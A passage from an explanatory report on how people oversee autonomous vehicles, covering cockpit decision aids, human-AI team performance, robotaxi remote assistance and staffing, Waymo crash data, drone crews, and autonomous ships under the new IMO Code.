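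The aid saved time in one of the three emergencies. After an engine failure, pilots with highlights decided 99 seconds faster than those with only the table, and pilots with both highlights and recommendations decided 119 seconds faster. When a passenger had a heart attack, recommendations alone saved no time, apparently because pilots stopped to check them. Thirty of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was seeing so much information in one place, which the version without AI also provided.

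The "AI" here was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. A better model might have included traffic, but it would still leave out something that the pilots would have to consider themselves.

Researchers are trying other roles for cockpit assistants. In HAIKU, a European Union project that ended in 2025, one assistant was meant to detect when a pilot was startled and direct attention to the instruments that mattered. Language models could also summarise the long notices about closed runways and broken equipment that crews read before a flight. If a summary left out a closed runway, the crew could miss the closure, which is the kind of omission error that Skitka's team measured.

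### Does the pair beat either one alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large gain), but slightly worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). If only the measured score matters, these averages favor using the better of the two alone.

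The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

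Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while those who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong moments. The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, so this evidence is specifically about augmented intelligence.

These results apply only partly to vehicles. The participants included doctors, but also students and online workers, and many did simple tasks with a fixed set of answers. A pilot is an expert who can ask a controller for more information and often has to act under time pressure. The experiments also had to use tasks that the person and the AI could each do alone, which excludes much of what the F-35's sensor fusion does, since no pilot could merge that many readings by hand. Where the law requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is between people with and without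 the aid, and those results favour the aid.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since. If the pattern holds, better AI will raise the pair's performance while making the person's corrections less useful on routine cases. People would then be most valuable in situations the AI was not built for, such as the rush to Hanover. A test of routine cases would not measure that value.

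### Explanations, confidence and training

Adding explanations to an aid's advice made no significant difference to how well the person and the aid performed together across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined. Zhang and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that an explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive, even to experts, which may explain this result. Explanations do reduce overreliance in some conditions, mainly when checking the explanation is much easier than redoing the task.

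Displaying the aid's confidence looks better in that review, where several studies found that it helped people choose when to rely on the advice. But Vaccaro's team found no significant effect on overall performance, possibly because a person may follow the advice more selectively without having a better answer to replace it. The confidence figures also have to be accurate, because showing 90 per cent confidence when the aid is right 60 per cent of the time makes things worse.

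Training helps with one of the two errors. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, participants who were taught about automation bias followed less bad advice but missed just as many problems the aid didn't flag. Working in pairs did not help with either error. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey let some trainees see an aid fail during practice, and those trainees then checked its advice more carefully, though not always carefully enough. Both were small laboratory studies, but their results make sense, because people warned about bad advice have something specific to check but still have nothing to react to when the aid misses a problem.

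Another approach is to make people think first by delaying the recommendation until they have made an initial choice. This reduces overreliance, but people dislike it and get no help while they decide. One pilot in the diversion study compared it to good crew practice, in which a captain asks for the first officer's view before giving an opinion.

The continuous highlights were meant to help earlier without suggesting an answer. *AI, Help Me Think* (2025), by Leon Reicherts and colleagues, tested a similar approach using language models for investment decisions. One assistant recommended what to do, and the other commented on reasoning that participants had already written down. The comments fitted better with people's own thinking and led to slightly better decisions, while the recommendations took less effort and offered more new ideas. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025)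 draws on both lines of research to argue for tools that support the steps of a decision. Supporting those steps is easier in cruise, when pilots have time to prepare, than in the last half-minute before a collision.

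## Remote staff overseeing many vehicles

In a driverless taxi, software makes the driving decisions and a person in an office, sometimes on another continent, advises it. This reverses the roles in a cockpit, where an aid advises the pilot, who decides. Each car needs help only occasionally, so one person can serve dozens of cars, as long as they don't all need help at once.

### How a robotaxi asks for help

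In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and the other six (Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro) sent replies that describe much the same procedure:

1. The car meets something its software is unsure about, such as an odd road closure, and slows or stops if necessary.
2. It sends a request to a remote worker, in some systems with a plan for the worker to approve.
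3. The worker looks at the scene, then answers a question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
4. The software checks the answer against what the sensors now detect, and follows it, delays it or rejects it.

A Motional car stuck in a crowded pick-up area, for example, might get a suggestion to make two lane changes and go round. In a Waymo video explaining its system, a car holds back from a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter the route.

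Waymo's cars also send requests for help when they could safely continue without it, and the software usually resolves the problem before anyone answers. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether a passenger has left or the seats are dirty. A more experienced team, all in the United States, handles collisions, police and towing.

The worker is in the loop only while the car is waiting for an answer. For the rest of the trip, nobody at Waymo watches that particular car. This avoids the vigilance problem of Level 2 driving, but the software has to detect when it needs help. If it assigns high confidence to a wrong decision, it sends no request.

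A remote worker can also give a wrong answer. The companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the inquiry, cites an NTSB investigation that casts doubt on this. A Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The software is probably better at detecting a cyclist in a suggested path than at catching a mistake about what a sign or a stopped bus means. Questions about meaning are also the ones a car is most likely to need a person to answer.

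### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, the worker gives information or advice, and the software keeps control of the steering, brakes and accelerator. In remote driving, the worker operates those controls over a radio link. SAE International treats a remote driver as a driver, so the distinction affects whether a car counts as driverless.

Tesla is the only one of the seven that lets staff drive its cars remotely. As a last resort, they can take over a car that is stationary or nearly so and drive it at up to 10 mph, for example to move it out of a dangerous spot without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in a fast lane next to the shoulder. A worker can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

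| Company | Where the remote staff are | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 milliseconds one way from US centres, 250 from abroad (medians) |
| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 milliseconds from car to worker, 80 back |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
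| Nuro | United States | 200 milliseconds one way |
| Aurora | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | Not disclosed |

These delays would greatly affect a remote driver. At 30 mph a car travels 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, so the driver would see the view from 3.4 metres behind the car's current position. If the return link were equally slow, the car would travel another 3.4 metres before the driver's response reached it. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

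The companies have the better argument on this point. A worker who takes several seconds to look at a scene and answer cannot prevent a collision, even over a perfect connection. A late answer is much less dangerous when the car is stationary. The office's complaint about qualifications is harder to dismiss. About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines and need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo trains them on local American road rules and keeps the most complex cases for its US staff. It is not known whether the worker in the school bus case was in the Philippines.

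### How many cars one person can serve

Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one worker for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. Waymo treats the ratio of workers to vehicles as confidential in its letter to Markey, even though the letter gives both numbers. The other companies did not say how many remote workers they have.

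Researchers who study the control of several robots, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, use a simple formula for fan-out, the number of vehicles that one person can oversee at once:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can manage without attention, and interaction time is how long the person spends on it when it needs help. The 1 in the formula counts the vehicle the person is currently helping.

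In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, each car needs 20 seconds of help every 30 minutes. It runs for 1,780 seconds between requests, so the fan-out (the number of cars one worker can handle) is 1,780/20 + 1 = 90. On average, about 33 workers are busy.

| Help each car needs | Cars per worker | Workers busy, for 3,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds every 30 minutes | 90 | 33 |
| 2 minutes every 30 minutes | 15 | 200 |
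| 20 seconds every 3 minutes | 9 | 333 |

A company can therefore cut its remote staff in two ways, by making its cars need help less often and by making their requests quicker for people to answer. Motional reports progress on the first. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote sessions in 2022 but account for about 6 per cent now, because its cars have become better at going round them.

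Thirty-three workers is only the average need, so a company that hired exactly that many would leave passengers waiting, because even unrelated requests arrive unevenly. When requests are unrelated, a few spare workers are enough to keep waits short. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 26 seconds with 34 workers on duty, but less than a second with 40.

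The formula's main flaw is that it assumes each car's requests are independent of the others'. But cars in the same city share the same weather, roadworks and mobile network, and all run the same software. Suppose a shared problem makes 600 of the 3,000 cars request help within the same minute, which creates 12,000 seconds of work. If 33 of the 40 workers are still busy with ordinary requests, the other seven need about half an hour to clear the backlog. Meanwhile, the stopped cars block other cars, which may then request help too.

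Markey's office asked all seven companies how often their cars need help, and all refused to say. California's regulator has since provided some of this information. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars made 161,824 stops involving remote assistance in the state from July to September 2026, or 4.9 for every 1,000 miles and about four for every 100 rides.

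Those stops average 73 an hour. Even if each took a worker two minutes, fewer than three workers would be handling them at a typical moment. Most of the 70 workers must therefore be there for other reasons, such as requests that don't stop the car, work in other states and busy periods. Waymo also claims in its letter that requests per mile have fallen substantially over time. The California rate was the same in the second and third quarters of 2026, which doesn't support the claim, but the period is too short to refute it.

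### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and the 600-car problem stopped being hypothetical.

Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is safe. These checks take little staff time on a normal day, when few lights are out. On the day of a power cut in San Francisco, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, according to *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, a Reuters analysis. The power cut caused what Waymo called a "concentrated spike" in requests. Workers fell behind, and cars waited in the road for answers.

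Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, at a hearing in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled, but later gave the commission its data on the stoppages. San Francisco's emergency and transport agencies described three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. They also described long waits for the city's emergency dispatchers, and said their own records could not give a complete picture.

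The cars could mostly do the driving, but the system for getting help from staff failed. Hiring more staff would be expensive, because they would have nothing to do on almost all other days. It would be cheaper to stop cars from sending the same question hundreds of times. Once one worker has confirmed that the lights are out across a district, the company could send that answer to every car there. Cars also need a safe way to wait, preferably at the kerb and clear of fire engines.

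Aurora requires that a lorry stay safe even if no remote worker answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. This requirement is sensible but hard to meet in a city, where there may be no free space at the kerb. Zoox monitors how busy its remote workers are and can take cars out of service if the workers get overloaded. That works when demand rises gradually but may be too slow for a sudden surge.

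Before deciding on Waymo's request to expand in California, the California Public Utilities Commission had the company submit its procedures for keeping passengers safe during operational disruptions. It approved the request in August 2026, and the approval covers 18 counties (CPUC, 2026).

### The safety record of driverless cars

Waymo has the only driverless fleet with enough published data to judge. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and more than 300 million by October, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026).

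Waymo reports that over the 271.3 million miles its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The second figure works out at about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The benefit varies a lot by type of crash:

| Crashes with any injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
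|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The smallest improvement is in front-to-rear crashes, as one would expect if other people caused most of the remaining crashes. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, but it has much less control over whether it is hit from behind.

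Waymo's researchers base the expected numbers on police-reported crashes and miles driven for passenger vehicles in the same cities, on the same kinds of road and excluding motorways. They adjust the rates towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because police never hear about roughly a third of them. They don't adjust the rate for serious crashes in this way, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should in that comparison. The data on Waymo's own crashes come from federally required reports. This method is much better than Tesla's comparison of FSD with the national average, but it is still one that the company chose.

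The insurers' institute IIHS has checked the result independently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal reports on 736 crashes of several companies' driverless and supervised cars between 2021 and 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of these crashes to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on it. Of those, 64 involved Waymo's cars in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and other drivers hit them from behind 40 per cent less often.

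Both studies report fewer crashes overall for the cars, but the size of the reduction differs. In San Francisco, Waymo claims 90 per cent fewer injury crashes, while IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of only 35 per cent in police-reportable crashes. Part of the difference comes from counting different crashes over different years. The comparison group may also contribute, since IIHS used crash rates for the whole urban area and did not adjust them for the busy streets where Waymo's cars drive. The gap is wider in Austin, where Waymo claims 84 per cent fewer injury crashes and IIHS found a crash rate 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, though from a small sample.

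The IIHS method also depends on the researchers' judgement, and they consider it unsustainable as the number of crash reports grows. Their main criticism is that federal rules do not require mileage figures for driverless cars. The rules do not require them for Level 2 systems either. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but it was the only company the researchers could compare with human drivers.

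Analysts also object that Waymo's own figures come only from urban roads the company has already mapped, and that the rarest and worst crashes are hard to judge from the data (Quartz, 2026). At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths in Waymo's 271 million miles. That is too few to estimate a death rate with any precision, although the result for serious injuries is encouraging.

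Crash rates also leave out some of what goes wrong with driverless cars, such as blocking a fire engine or passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. They don't show how a company behaves after a crash either. In 2023 a car from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, hit and then dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The crash led to the end of Cruise's robotaxi programme.

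With these reservations, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets is strong, and much stronger than the evidence for any Level 2 system. The result reflects Waymo's whole operation, including its remote staff, its maps and its choice of where to operate, so it does not apply to another company's cars or to a privately owned car that can go anywhere.

### Robotaxi services in late 2026

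Waymo operates in 15 American cities, up from six in February, according to 商傳媒's *Waymo自動駕駛營收成長虧損擴大 Alphabet仍重金投資AI* (2026). Hubbard reports that it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, and it plans to expand to London and Tokyo. But the company stopped using motorways for more than two months, until the end of July, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for. Each new city adds more of these situations, which is one reason the need for remote staff may not shrink as fast as the software improves.

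Other American services are much smaller. Tesla has run one in Austin since June 2025, but a California official said in March the company was not operating an autonomous service in California, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. Zoox received a federal exemption for its purpose-built vehicle in July and began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August, though its rides in San Francisco were still free.

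China has the other large robotaxi industry. Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service reached more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Its rival Pony.ai aimed that year for one remote assistant per 30 cars, fewer cars per worker than Waymo's figures imply. Both numbers are over a year old, and Chinese companies do not publish the crash data needed for a comparison like the IIHS one.

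*Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the division of Alphabet that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. The division has other businesses too, but remote assistance is unlikely to explain much of the loss. Keeping 70 posts filled day and night takes about 300 full-time workers, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Waymo told Markey that these workers are a small part of the staff behind its fleet, which also includes mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards and test drivers. Its cars drove nearly half their California miles last quarter without a passenger, and those miles also required charging and maintenance.

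### Why a Predator needed 168 people

The US Air Force learned earlier that operating uncrewed vehicles still takes many people. In 2011 it estimated that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people. The larger Reaper needed about 180, while an F-16 fighter, with a pilot on board, needed fewer than 100 for a mission.

The comparison is a little unfair to the drone, because an F-16 mission usually lasts a few hours, while a Predator patrol is continuous. The patrol needed 168 people mainly because it ran around the clock. A Predator needed a pilot and a sensor operator at the controls at all times, which takes more than eight people working 40 hours a week. A second crew near the runway handled take-off and landing, because the satellite link was too slow for a pilot in Nevada to land the aircraft safely. Mechanics had to maintain several aircraft to keep one on station.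 The drone also sent back far more video than a fighter, and a large share of the 168 were analysts who watched and interpreted it.

So the Predator was uncrewed but had very little autonomy. Its staff did nearly all the work a crew would have done, and also ran a radio link and studied the video. In the fan-out formula, its neglect time was close to zero. A robotaxi differs mainly in that it can drive for long periods without attention, and no one needs to study what its cameras record.

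Newer military systems have removed some of these jobs. The Reaper can now take off and land automatically over a satellite link, which reduces the need for a crew at the distant airfield. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to have software pick out objects in drone video, so that analysts would not have to watch all of it. But a large drone on a long patrol still needs mechanics, shifts of operators and people to interpret the video, and analysts can have more to check when software finds more objects.

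Small drones need no runway and little maintenance, so a few people can carry and launch them. But many still need one pilot's full attention for the whole flight, so an army that wants to fly a thousand of them at once needs roughly a thousand pilots, unless the drones can do more by themselves.

The obvious way to save staff is to have one pilot command several aircraft, as newer fighter programmes intend, or one shore centre oversee several ships. In the 2000s the Air Force tried an early version, a control station from which one pilot could fly up to four Predators. It worked better for aircraft in transit or circling quietly than for aircraft in action. The assumption that requests for help arrive independently is even less safe in combat than in a power cut, because an enemy who jams the radio links or attacks a formation creates trouble for every aircraft at once, and may do so deliberately.

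## Ships that navigate with small crews or none

A ship at sea can usually wait longer than a robotaxi for an answer from shore, but it is much harder to reach when something breaks. Software can already steer a large ship past other traffic for days. Most merchant ships that use it still carry a crew, partly because the law requires one and partly because someone has to look after the engines.

### From a radar echo to a change of course

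An autonomous navigation system gets information about other ships mainly from radar, cameras and radio transponders. Radar measures distance and bearing by day or night, but echoes from rain and waves can hide a small boat. Cameras can distinguish a ferry from a trawler, but only at shorter range than radar. The transponders, known as AIS, broadcast a ship's identity, position, course and speed. Most larger ships must carry one, but a crew can switch it off or transmit a false position. A newer system that authenticates its messages should become a permitted alternative in January 2028, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

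The software combines these readings into one track per ship, and it can merge or swap tracks just as a fighter's display can. Like the radar plotting systems on ordinary bridges, it then predicts each ship's closest approach, assuming that nobody changes course or speed. Suppose ship B is x nautical miles east and y north of ship A, and moves at u knots east and w knots north relative to A. The time and distance of closest approach are:

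t = −(xu + yw) / (u² + w²)

d = √((x + ut)² + (y + wt)²)

If t is negative, the ships have already passed their closest point.

Suppose B is 4 miles east and 3 north of A, and moves at 12 knots west and 6 south relative to A. Then:

t = (48 + 18) / (144 + 36) = 0.367 hours = 22 minutes

In that time B moves 4.4 miles west and 2.2 south relative to A, which puts it 0.4 miles west and 0.8 north:

d = √(0.4² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.9 miles

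An officer in mid-ocean would probably want more room than that, while in the Singapore Strait 0.9 miles would be generous.

To choose a manoeuvre, the software also needs to know how A itself is moving. If A is heading north at 10 knots, B must be doing about 12.6 knots towards the west-north-west. The software can then repeat the calculation for each thing A might do:

| What ship A does | Closest approach | Time until then |
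|---|---|---|
| Holds course and speed | 0.9 miles | 22 minutes |
| Turns 30 degrees to starboard (right) | 1.8 miles | 16 minutes |
| Slows to 5 knots | 2.7 miles | 21 minutes |
| Turns 30 degrees to port (left) | 0.3 miles | 36 minutes |

These figures assume that A responds instantly. A loaded cargo ship needs a minute or two to turn and much longer to lose half its speed, so real software also needs a model of how the ship handles.

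### Rules for people who know the sea

The international collision regulations of 1972, known as COLREG, determine which ship should give way. When two powered ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard. An overtaking ship keeps clear of the one ahead. When two powered ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other normally holds its course and speed so that it stays predictable. In the example, A has B on its starboard side, so A must give way, and turning to starboard takes it safely behind B.

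Basic collision avoidance is easy to program. A typical system simulates many possible courses and speeds, rejects any that pass too close to an obstacle, and penalises any others that break a rule or stray from the route. But the collision regulations were written for trained sailors to interpret. They require "early and substantial" action without giving a distance or an angle, so each software maker has to pick its own numbers.

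The collision rules also require the ship holding its course to act once the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone, and allow it to act sooner if the other is clearly not keeping clear. The software therefore has to guess what another crew intends, and if it turns too early, it may cancel out that crew's manoeuvre. When three ships meet, one may have to hold its course for the second and turn for the third, because the rules mostly deal with ships in pairs.

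Good seamanship is harder still to encode. Under COLREG, a crew that follows the other rules must also take any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", and may have to break a rule to avoid immediate danger. An experienced officer gives a fishing boat extra room because it may turn suddenly, or slows down before a blind bend in a channel. Programmers can add such habits one by one, but they have no complete list to check the program against.

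When ships cannot see each other in or near fog or other restricted visibility, neither may hold its course and expect the other to keep clear. Both must go at a safe speed and work out how to avoid a collision. Ships count as "in sight" only if one can observe the other visually, and it is unclear whether a thermal camera qualifies. An autonomous ship with a thermal camera might detect another ship through haze and hold its course, while the other ship's crew, with only a radar echo, applied the fog rule. A similar conflict caused the aircraft collision over Überlingen, where the two crews followed different instructions.

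IMO's new Code for autonomous ships does not solve these problems. The adopted text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), calls for autonomous ships to comply with COLREG and gives them no privileges over other ships. Any action they take to avoid a collision should be timely, based on an assessment of the risk, and unlikely to create another serious danger. These goals are sensible, but designers and national authorities still have to decide what counts as good seamanship in software.

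### Merchant ships and their remaining crews

The best-known civil project is the *Yara Birkeland*, a battery-powered container ship that carries fertiliser 11 nautical miles from a Norwegian factory to the port of Brevik. The fertiliser company Yara and the maritime technology firm Kongsberg announced the ship in 2017 and expected it to sail autonomously from 2020. Yara says the ship made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023.

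In 2024 Kongsberg reported that the crew of the *Yara Birkeland* had fallen from five to three and would soon be two. Robot arms could moor the ship, but the law still required people on the bridge. Staff at a control centre in Horten monitored it and two other cargo ships, and could send engineers or steer remotely if necessary. One operator there oversaw all three ships, far fewer vehicles per operator than at Waymo, and at least one of the ships still had its own crew.

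Japanese and Korean companies have tried longer voyages. In 2022 the Japanese container ship *Suzaku* navigated itself for nearly all of a 790-kilometre round trip from Tokyo Bay, while a shore centre monitored it. The Nippon Foundation, which funded the trial, has since helped bring similar systems into commercial service, including on a passenger ferry in the Inland Sea. Also in 2022, software from Avikus, part of the Korean shipbuilding group HD Hyundai, steered the gas carrier *Prism Courage* for about half of its voyage from the United States to South Korea. Both ships had crews on board who could take over, so the trials provide good evidence that software can navigate but little evidence about whether a ship can manage without people.

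Commercial vessels with nobody aboard are mostly small and do specialised work. Fenstad (2026), in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord*, reports that Reach Subsea, a Norwegian company that inspects and maintains underwater equipment, has two such vessels, working in the North Sea and in Australian waters. A company vice-president said Reach had to convince the authorities that it had at least as much control over them as over a crewed vessel. Haagensen (2026), in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, describes uncrewed vessels that the survey company Ocean Infinity uses to watch coasts in the Middle East. Operators in one shore centre can monitor several at once and step in when needed.

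In *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, Krogness describes an arrangement closer to a robotaxi's, in which the vessel navigates itself and alerts a navigator on shore when it needs support. But the industry has scaled back its ambitions. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) sees attention moving from fully crewless ships to a mixture of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported ones. Kei is an executive at the American Bureau of Shipping and so hears what owners plan to build.

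### A code with a master ashore

IMO adopted the Code in May 2026. It covers cargo ships and applies to each autonomous or remotely operated function, even if a crew on board does everything else. Because it is voluntary, each government decides whether to use it. IMO planned to begin organising a trial period in December 2026 and to develop a binding version in 2028. It expects to adopt that version by July 2030, and it would take effect on 1 January 2032.

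Under the Code, every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times and can intervene. The master may work from a control centre on shore, but should be on board if anybody else is. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, provided only one is responsible at any moment. The confusion over who was steering the USS *John S. McCain* shows why this condition is sensible. A master should have enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking over.

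The master also has to approve the voyage plan, and any change to it, before the software can use it. The software can then follow the route and avoid traffic without further approval, which puts the master on the loop. The Code calls for "ample time" to take control but doesn't define how long that is, whereas the UN rule for Level 3 cars specifies ten seconds. A single number would make little sense for ships, since a tanker in mid-ocean and a ferry entering harbour need very different amounts of warning. But without a set minimum, the master's responsibility could be mostly nominal on a badly designed ship.

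The Code is stricter about remote staff than American robotaxi companies are. Under the Code, remote operators should be at least as well qualified as seafarers doing the same job at sea. Adding a second ship to a control centre approved to run one may require reassessing whether its staff can cope. An abnormal situation that affects several ships at once should trigger an alarm, which would help with the kind of simultaneous demand that overwhelmed Waymo's staff in San Francisco.

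### Uncrewed naval vessels

Navies have gone further in removing crews. The US military's research agency, DARPA, launched *Sea Hunter*, a 40-metre vessel for tracking submarines, in 2016. It later sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back without a crew, although people from an escort ship boarded briefly to check its electrical and propulsion systems. Its sister ship, *Seahawk*, joined the Navy's operational fleet in April 2026 and was due to deploy with an aircraft carrier's escorts, according to SOFX's *US Navy Names Seven Contractors for At-Sea MUSV Prototype Testing*.

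DARPA's *Defiant*, completed in 2025, has no provision for people. A ship without bunks, toilets, a galley or passageways can be smaller and simpler. However, nobody can easily go inside *Defiant* to fix it at sea, so its designers gave it spare machinery to keep it running if some parts fail.

The Navy is now buying uncrewed vessels in larger numbers. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (Ceder, 2026) reports that in September the Navy ordered 30 medium vessels at an average of $40 million each, with ten coming from each of Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries and Saronic. The first should arrive by the end of September 2027. Seven companies had completed sea tests, including Leidos, which built *Seahawk* but did not win an order. Seapower's *U.S. Navy Announces Seven Companies Selected for MUSV Marketplace At-Sea Demonstrations* says that each company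 that passed would receive $15 million and become eligible for production.

Two companies sued the government in July over the Navy's selection, which had left them out, according to Ceder (2026) in *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy after losing out*. Harper (2026) reports in *Navy prepares to add new sea drones and vendors to online marketplace* that the Navy was already inviting more designs in September.

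Ukraine has had far more success in combat with much less autonomy. Its sea drones often look like speedboats without seats, and many carry explosives to ram into a ship. They are mainly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each, Reuters reported in August 2025, while the American boats meant to move in swarms without human command can cost a few million dollars. Reuters credits the Ukrainian boats with effectively neutralising Russia's Black Sea Fleet, though missiles also did a lot of the damage and sank the fleet's flagship, the *Moskva*, in 2022. Remote control was clearly good enough for these attacks. Giving each boat its own operator is practical when an attack uses a handful of boats on a one-way trip, but it would not be for hundreds of vessels patrolling for months.

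| Vessel | What the machine does alone | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| *Sea Hunter*, *Seahawk* | Follows a route and avoids other ships | Set the mission, monitor it, take over if needed |
| *Defiant* | The same, and manages its own machinery for long periods | Set the mission, repair the ship between voyages |
| New US medium vessels | Navigates for most of a voyage | Choose the mission, the equipment on board and how to use it |
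| Ukrainian sea drones | Holds a course and speed, with more automation on some models | Steer by video, choose the target and attack |

### Two accidents off California

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing small drone boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat ran into its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters, which obtained videos. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) reports that the moving boat approached at high speed and hit a wave just before the impact.

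A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who received no medical treatment.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error combined to cause both accidents. One problem was faulty communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another company. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, and Reuters did not establish whether the moving boat had detected the stalled one. A stationary boat is an easy case for the closest-approach formula, so that calculation is unlikely to have failed. More likely, a correct command failed to reach the engine, or nobody stopped the other boats when the first one failed.

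The Pentagon indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The Navy office that buys drone boats came under review after a series of setbacks. Its admiral had already lost the job because of a complaint that the Navy's inspector general had upheld, not because of the accidents. The same office still invited proposals for larger uncrewed vessels that August, and 13 months later Saronic was among the companies that won the order for 30.

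### What a crew would have handled

A ship's engineers spend much of their time on small repairs, such as replacing a clogged filter or a leaking seal. Without them, a minor fault can grow over weeks until the ship stops. The *Yara Birkeland* avoids most of this problem because its trip takes about an hour and mechanics can reach it in port, but ocean-going cargo ships spend too long between ports to rely on this. The Code's maintenance chapter allows qualified people to monitor and correct faults remotely, but they cannot replace a seal that way. Keeping one mechanic on board would require the master to be there too. For long voyages, a small crew may therefore remain cheaper than the duplicate machinery needed to sail without one.

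Losing the link to shore is rarely urgent in open water, but a ship that breaks down four miles off a coast and drifts towards it at 2 knots will run aground in two hours. The Code calls for planned "fallback states" for such failures, and more than one should be available at any time where the risk justifies it. A hacked control centre could be worse than a lost link, since the ship would keep receiving commands, but from the attackers. The Code therefore calls for a way to cut the centre off and put the ship in a fallback state until a secure centre, or somebody on board, can take control.

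In war, an enemy will try to break the communications link to a remote-controlled boat. The boat also depends on whoever provides that link. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a request to activate Starlink, his company SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. A boat that could navigate the last stretch by itself would depend less on such decisions, but its commanders would be less able to call off the attack.

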